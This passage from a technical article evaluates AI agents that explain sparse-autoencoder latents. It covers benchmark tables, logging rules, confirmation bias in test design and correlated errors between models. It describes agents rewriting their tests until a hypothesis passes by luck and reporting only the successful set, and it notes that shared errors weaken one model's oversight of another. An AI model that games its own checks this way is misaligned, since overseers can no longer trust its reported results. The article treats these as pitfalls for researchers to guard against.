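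A rule written down before the measurement could have prevented both errors. For example, an agent could drop any Portuguese candidate that activates more strongly on a translation than on the original, a rule that a simple program can apply without interpreting anything. For clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 could have set a maximum activation for a symptom-free history in advance.

More testing did not reliably lead to better choices. Sol wrote an average of 115 different texts per task, the most of any agent, but ranked seventh overall. Kimi K3 ranked first with an average of 39. Opus 5 measured the reference latent in 52 of its 60 investigations but chose a different latent in 27 of those. Measuring the reference latent was therefore not enough to make an agent choose it, though some of the alternatives may have been reasonable.

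### Results on held-out sentences

The benchmark's eight Portuguese sentences and 12 other texts exposed faults that the agents had missed. The table shows the latents the agents chose in one run.

| Latent chosen by | Portuguese sentences with zero activation | AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (same as the reference) | 0 of 8 | 1.00 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 8 | 1.00 | 89 |
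| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 8 | 0.96 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 of 8 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 of 8 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 of 8 | 0.70 | 0 |

A single passage can be misleading. The latent that Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and Luna chose was much more active than the reference latent on one of Sol's passages, about Sunday mornings, but stayed at zero on a held-out sentence about children playing in the rain.

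In this task, every latent that separated the held-out sentences well also made the model write Portuguese when used for steering, and none of the others did. But even a latent with a perfect AUROC can activate weakly. Sol's latent was very selective, but on the Portuguese sentences it ranked about 643rd on average among all latents in the layer, while the reference latent ranked 13th.

### What to log and what to hold back

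An agent that revises its hypothesis usually rewrites the tests as well, which gives it several chances to pass by luck. Suppose a hypothesis has a true hit rate of 70%, and the agent requires at least eight hits from ten new texts. The hypothesis passes on the first set of texts 38% of the time. If the agent may write up to five sets, the hypothesis passes at least once 91% of the time, even if it never changes. A reader who sees only the successful set can't tell a lucky pass from a real improvement.

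The log should therefore make it possible to count the attempts. Liu and colleagues' instructions for Claude Code are a good starting point. Every run gets its own numbered folder, and the agent may not repeat steps inside an old one. After each round, it records the scores, what it changed, why it did so and what it concluded. For tests of a hypothesis, the log should also include:

- the exact wording of every hypothesis, including the rejected ones
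- every text, with its label and the predicted result, saved before the measurement
- the activation, the token on which it occurred and the threshold
- the models and prompts used in each role

With the labels saved in advance, a reader can check whether the agent reclassified an awkward near-miss after seeing its activation.

The final test needs texts that played no part in the revisions. Researchers can set aside a random sample of natural passages that activate the latent, drawn from its whole range of activations, before the loop starts, because choosing them doesn't depend on the hypothesis. A judge can later use this sample to measure coverage, which would have exposed the flaw in the explanation about Italian articles. A generator outside the loop should write the matching texts and near-misses only after the agent has fixed the final wording of the hypothesis. Someone should then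 label them without seeing the activations.

These texts also have to suit the claim being tested. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a latent for a grammatical pattern should still respond when the words change, whereas a latent for a particular word need not. For example, replacing "refund" with "money back" is a fair test of the hypothesis "a customer asks for a refund" but not of "the word 'refund'".

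Because later revisions can be worse than earlier ones, the agent should keep every version. DAFI returns the version with the best scores instead of the last one. But those scores come from the tests that guided the revisions, so they are likely to be too high. A safer procedure uses one set of texts for revising, another for choosing among the finished versions, and a third for the reported result. If the chosen explanation fails on the third set, the agent can revise it further, but it then needs a new third set.

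Another safeguard is to test the agent on new latents. Liu and colleagues let DAFI collect lessons from 120 latents and measured its progress on 50 others. The share of these 50 that met all of DAFI's criteria, including those for the latent's effect on output, rose from 58% to 92%, so the lessons carry over to other latents. However, DAFI could revise each explanation against the same criteria that decided whether it passed, so the result does not show how well the finished explanations would do on new texts.

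An agent may also remember the answer from its training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that evaluations based on reproducing earlier analyses can hide memorization. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) recounts that Claude Opus 4.1 can recite which components form a well-known circuit in GPT-2. Neuronpedia's explanations are public, so an agent may have seen some of them in training even if it has no internet access. A newly trained autoencoder avoids this problem, because nobody has published explanations of its latents.

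## What is missed when the generator shares the interpreter's assumptions

A hypothesis can pass a test on new texts not used to revise it and still leave out a large share of a latent's activations. This happens when the generator omits the same cases as the interpreter. If the interpreter was shown only passages with "don't stop" and wrote "'stop' after 'don't'", a generator given this explanation is unlikely to write "won't stop".

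### Which errors each test can expose

The psychology paper *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) analyzes how people search for a rule, and its argument also applies to latents. If a hypothesis about a latent is too narrow, every text that fits it also activates the latent, so a generator can write a thousand such texts without finding an error. When the hypothesis is too broad, a generator that writes enough varied texts will find some that fit it but don't activate the latent.

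Klayman and Ha distinguish four tests. Two start from the hypothesis and two from cases whose result the tester already knows.

| Test | For a latent | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Positive hypothesis test | Write a text that fits the hypothesis and measure the activation | Too broad |
| Negative hypothesis test | Write a near-miss and measure the activation | Too narrow |
| Positive target test | Take a passage that activates the latent and check whether it fits | Too narrow |
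| Negative target test | Take a passage that leaves the latent inactive and check whether it fits | Too broad |

People mostly use the two positive tests. Klayman and Ha argue that this habit, which psychologists had called confirmation bias, is often sensible, since a positive test can refute a hypothesis. If the property is rare and the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases, a case that fits the hypothesis is more likely to refute it than a random case that doesn't. Latents rarely activate, so generation scoring is a reasonable first test.

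Near-misses can also fail to expose a wrong explanation, as with the latent for "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Under the narrow explanation, which covers only "don't", a generator might write "The bus stop was empty", "Please stop talking" and "Don't go" as near-misses. The latent would stay inactive on all three, so the explanation would pass both kinds of generated test. The error would appear only if the generator included other negations, as in "The rain won't stop". EleutherAI used this latent to warn that generated texts can miss whole modes of a latent's activation.

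### A latent with two patterns

Suppose a latent activates on one passage in 1,000. In 70% of those passages a customer cancels an order, and in the other 30% a programmer undoes a code change. The latent activates more weakly on the code passages, so the passages with the strongest activations are all about orders, and the interpreter writes "a customer cancels an order".

A generator writes 20 texts that fit this hypothesis, and all of them activate the latent. It also writes 20 near-misses, such as a complaint without a cancellation, a shop's cancellation policy and a customer placing an order, and none of them activate it. Both scores are perfect, but coverage is only 70%. Writing 200 texts of each kind would make the scores more precise but would not reveal the error.

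The tester could look for the missing pattern outside the hypothesis or among the latent's own activations. Let t be the share of corpus passages that activate the latent, h the share that fit the hypothesis, and m the share that activate the latent without fitting. The chance of finding an unexpected activation is then:

- m / (1 − h) for a random passage that doesn't fit the hypothesis
- m / t for a random passage that activates the latent

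Here t is 0.001, h is 0.0007 and m is 0.0003. A random passage outside the hypothesis has a 0.03% chance of exposing the error, and a random activating passage has a 30% chance, about 1,000 times as high. Near-misses aren't random, so those from a good generator can expose the error much more often than 0.03% of the time. But to match the activating passages, the generator would have to write about undoing code changes in almost a third of its near-misses, even though nothing in the explanation suggests that subject.

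### How many natural activations to read

If the tester draws ten activating passages at random, the chance that at least one shows pattern B is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. For a pattern with a share s of the activations, the number of passages needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s)

rounded up, which is roughly 3/s when s is small. One odd passage is easy to dismiss as noise, so the table also gives the number needed to see the pattern three times.

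| Share of activations | Passages to see it once | Passages to see it three times |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 19 |
| 10% | 29 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 628 |

A sample of 100 passages will therefore probably include any pattern with a share of 3% or more, but it can easily miss one with a share of 1%. A rare pattern may be disproportionately important for monitoring, for example if it accounts for most of a latent's activations in one application. The tester should then draw a separate sample from that application's text.

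These figures count passages in the sample, but a judge can still miss them. A judge who reads "a customer cancels an order" loosely might accept a passage in which a programmer cancels a software update. One precaution is to have the judge describe each passage before seeing the hypothesis, then ask whether the description fits it.

EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to be less related to what a latent seems to represent, and that explanations are harder to score on them. Some passages in the sample will therefore fit no pattern. If the tester records the strength of each activation, they can see whether the unexplained passages all activate the latent weakly or whether some activate it strongly enough to suggest a second pattern.

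Chen had one language model predict activations from explanations, and for 44 of 49 latents it scored higher on Neuronpedia's cropped snippets than on natural stretches of text. The two kinds of text also differed in length and composition, so the cropping may not explain the whole gap. An audit should still draw its passages directly from the corpus, with enough surrounding text for a judge to understand them.

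Audits of this kind can reveal many activations that an explanation misses. When Huang and colleagues searched a corpus, even highly rated explanations covered only half of the activations on average.

### Whether models test outside their own hypotheses

The invented generator wrote near-misses close to its hypothesis. Experiments with a classic puzzle suggest that real models often behave this way.

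In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and had them propose other triples to discover it. The rule was any increasing sequence. Many people guessed something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two, and then tried triples like 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules. Only six named the correct rule on their first attempt.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave similar puzzles to eight language models. They ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of eleven configurations. In each game, the model alternated between guessing the rule and testing a triple, for up to 45 turns. The researchers then calculated the ratio of tested triples that contradicted the model's current guess to those that fit it. With the standard prompt, this ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72,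 so every configuration mostly tested triples that fit its own guess. Configurations with a higher ratio tended to solve more puzzles.

They also tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. One asks for a triple that is the opposite of the previous one in some property. The other asks for two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. With these prompts, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56% across the six configurations with reasoning. Across the five without reasoning, it rose from 19% to 25% when the prompt asked for opposites and fell to 13% when it asked for two rules.

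Only the prompts changed, so this is better evidence that looking for contradictions helps than the correlation is. Other things clearly help too. When Qwen3-32B reasoned step by step, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

The prompt that asks for opposites also worked in a second task, in which a model places objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on. With this prompt, the average success rate of five reasoning configurations rose from 52% to 62%.

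Two differences limit what we can learn about latents from number puzzles. First, Jhaveri and colleagues chose mostly broad rules, so a model's first guess was usually too narrow and the right way to correct it was to test triples outside the guess. Explanations of latents are often too broad as well, and testing texts that fit the explanation exposes that error. Second, surprising results are easier to get with number puzzles. Klayman and Ha estimate that about one in six random triples is increasing, so even a careless test outside "even numbers that go up by two" has a fair chance of refuting that guess. A random text has less than a 0.1% chance of activating most latents. A prompt that only makes a generator write more near-misses will therefore help less than it did with numbers, unless those near-misses cover new subjects.

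### Hidden categories

Puzzles about the meaning of words are closer to the task of interpreting a latent. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), a model sees three items from a narrow part of a category and has to find the category. For example, the three items might all be vertebrates when the category is animals. An interpreter that sees only a latent's top passages is in much the same position.

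Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most, at 75%. Almost all the models held a guess that was too narrow in more than half of their turns. Models that more often tested items that fit their guess solved fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). Such items made up only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for models without extended reasoning. Part of this correlation may arise because stronger models both choose better tests and draw better conclusions from them.

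Each model also judged its own games, deciding in separate calls whether the proposed items belonged to the category. Bertolazzi and colleagues had a person check a sample of these judgments and found no clear link between the judge's mistakes and the player's success. The choice of tests mattered much more. The same could be true of latents, where a second model that corrects labels can't add texts the generator never wrote.

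In most of their failed games, the stronger models also proposed a rule about spelling at some point, such as "all items start with the letter a". Such rules are always wrong in this benchmark but often right for latents, as with the latent for "can't", so an agent that learned to avoid them would miss correct explanations.

Models can also recover quickly from a wrong guess. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that had to work out a hidden rule for accepting strings made of the letters a to d. After the rule accepted "a", the agent guessed that strings must end in "a". It dropped this guess after trying "ac", which the rule also accepted. It eventually found that a string needs more a's than b's, and classified all eight strings in the final quiz correctly. But this was a single puzzle with only four letters, where a few short strings can cover most of the possibilities, which isn't true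 of natural language.

### Functions with a known answer

For real latents, nobody has a complete list of what an explanation should mention. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the rule that the explanation should describe. Comparing an agent's explanations with those of human experts is less reliable because the experts' explanations can be subjective or incomplete, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* points out.

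Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues' *FIND* (2023), an early benchmark of this kind, contains more than 2,000 functions. In the functions most like latents, a language model, Vicuna-13B, scores a word from 0 to 1 for how strongly it relates to a hidden concept, such as road transport. Sixty of these functions respond to either of two concepts, for example winter sports or plants. Agents could try any words before describing the function.

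The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of all functions adequately. For the concept functions, Schwettmann and colleagues scored each description by whether a second model could use it to pick the right word out of three, so guessing would score about 0.33.

| What GPT-4 had to work with | Concept functions | Factual relations |
|---|---|---|
| Only words it chose itself | 0.56 | 0.78 |
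| Only a fixed set of examples | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| The examples, then words it chose itself | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The examples were two inputs related to the function and eight unrelated ones. For concepts, these ten inputs raised the score far more than all of GPT-4's own experiments did, and additional experiments did not raise it further. GPT-4 could evidently recognize the concept once it had seen a relevant word, but it had trouble finding one.

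Asking a generator for variety does not guarantee it. The agents tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", even though they were told in the prompt to choose a diverse and random selection, including obscure words, and warned that there might be more than one concept. Such simple words reveal nothing about a function for spiders or for *The New York Times*.

The factual relations, such as matching a country to its capital, show that an agent's own tests can still be valuable. Some of these functions have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for every country in Asia. Agents often missed such small exceptions, but testing after seeing the examples raised GPT-4's score on relations from 0.74 to 0.92. Examples seem most useful for finding the general subject, and experiments for finding its limits.

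Current agents would probably do better than GPT-4, which is an old model, but newer benchmarks don't show by how much. *Pando* (2026) trains rules into language models and has agents predict the models' decisions. Every agent receives the same ten random queries and their results, so the benchmark measures how well an agent interprets evidence but not how well it chooses what to test.

None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of shared assumptions. To measure it, researchers could build a unit that responds to two patterns, show the interpreter only one, and compare how often different generators find the other. One generator might be given only the explanation, a second might be another company's model, and a third might be given a random sample of activations.

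### Four things a generator can share with the interpreter

Shared assumptions have several sources, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

| What they share | Why a pattern stays hidden | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Both make the same mistakes | A generator from another model family |
| The example passages | The passages don't contain the pattern | Passages from the whole activation range |
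| The wording | The generator follows the explanation's categories | Withholding the explanation |
| An idea of natural text | The pattern occurs in text that neither would think to write | Corpus audits and searches that don't start from a hypothesis |

Using different models as generator and interpreter is the easiest change to make, but models from different companies still tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. After accounting for accuracy, this agreement was only about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company. In a second set of 349 models, the difference was about 7 points.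 More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, so the two best available models may be less independent than two weaker ones.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors.

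These studies cover exam questions and forecasts. None of them had models write tests for latents, and overlooking a pattern is a different kind of mistake from choosing a wrong answer. Still, the studies give little reason to expect a second model to cover most of what the first one misses. A tester can check this for a particular latent by giving two generators the same explanation and comparing the subjects of their near-misses. If both lists consist of complaints and shop policies, the second model has added little.

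A second model can't help much if the first explanation missed a pattern because the passages it was based on didn't contain it. Han and colleagues have their agent test several hypotheses because a single explanation often fails on latents that respond to distinct patterns. But the agent draws all its first hypotheses from the same top passages. In the invented case, it might propose "a customer cancels an order", "complaints to a shop", "online shopping" and "the word 'cancel'", none of which would lead it to test code.

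EleutherAI tested the remedy on GPT-2. Explanations written from only the strongest activations scored worse on detection and fuzzing than explanations written from the whole range. The scoring passages also came from the whole range, which favored the latter explanations, but a complete explanation has to cover that range. Sampling from the whole range takes no extra model calls, although it sometimes leads the interpreter to write a vaguer explanation. Grouping similar passages and having the interpreter explain each group may then help.

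If the generator is given example passages instead of an explanation, the explanation's wording can't affect the texts it writes. Tian and colleagues have tested this approach on thousands of latents, but they acknowledge that it assumes the passages capture how each latent behaves.

That assumption is risky for a latent with two patterns because they select the ten top passages and draw five more in a way that favors strong activations. Suppose pattern B activates the invented latent half as strongly as pattern A, and the chance of drawing a passage is proportional to its activation. Each of the five draws then has an 18% chance of showing pattern B, and the chance that all five miss it is 38%. In that case, the generator would receive 15 passages about canceled orders and write ten more, and the latent would get a perfect score. If the five draws ignored activation strength, the chance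 of missing pattern B would fall to 17%.

Even a generator that uses a different model from the interpreter, sees different passages and isn't given the explanation will tend to write clean, complete sentences. Latents can respond to text it is unlikely to write, such as broken tables, legal boilerplate, log files or text that a scanner has garbled. Adding more generators may not widen the range much. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett's finding that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

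A random sample of natural activations is the most direct remedy, but it misses kinds of text that the corpus lacks. A latent for a rare language or for chatbot conversations may hardly activate on ordinary web pages, so the corpus should include the kinds of text the subject model will be used on.

Some searches don't start from a hypothesis. Liu and colleagues scanned the whole vocabulary, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues used a generator that writes from a latent's direction. Both methods can turn up patterns that no interpreter has suggested.

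EleutherAI also proposed looking for counterexamples among latents with similar decoder directions. Its first attempt didn't fully account for latents that activate on the same text, so the results were preliminary. These neighboring latents could still suggest subjects for near-misses. If one of the invented latent's neighbors activates on software updates, a generator given this hint might try a sentence about undoing an update.

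A large test run also produces material for such a search without extra generation, since it measures every latent in the layer on every text. A tester can take the texts the generator wrote for other latents and list those that activated a given latent most strongly. The invented latent's list would probably include texts written for latents about programming.

The final score has to reflect whatever the search finds. Otherwise an explanation can keep perfect scores despite contrary evidence, as the one about Italian articles did in Liu and colleagues' work.
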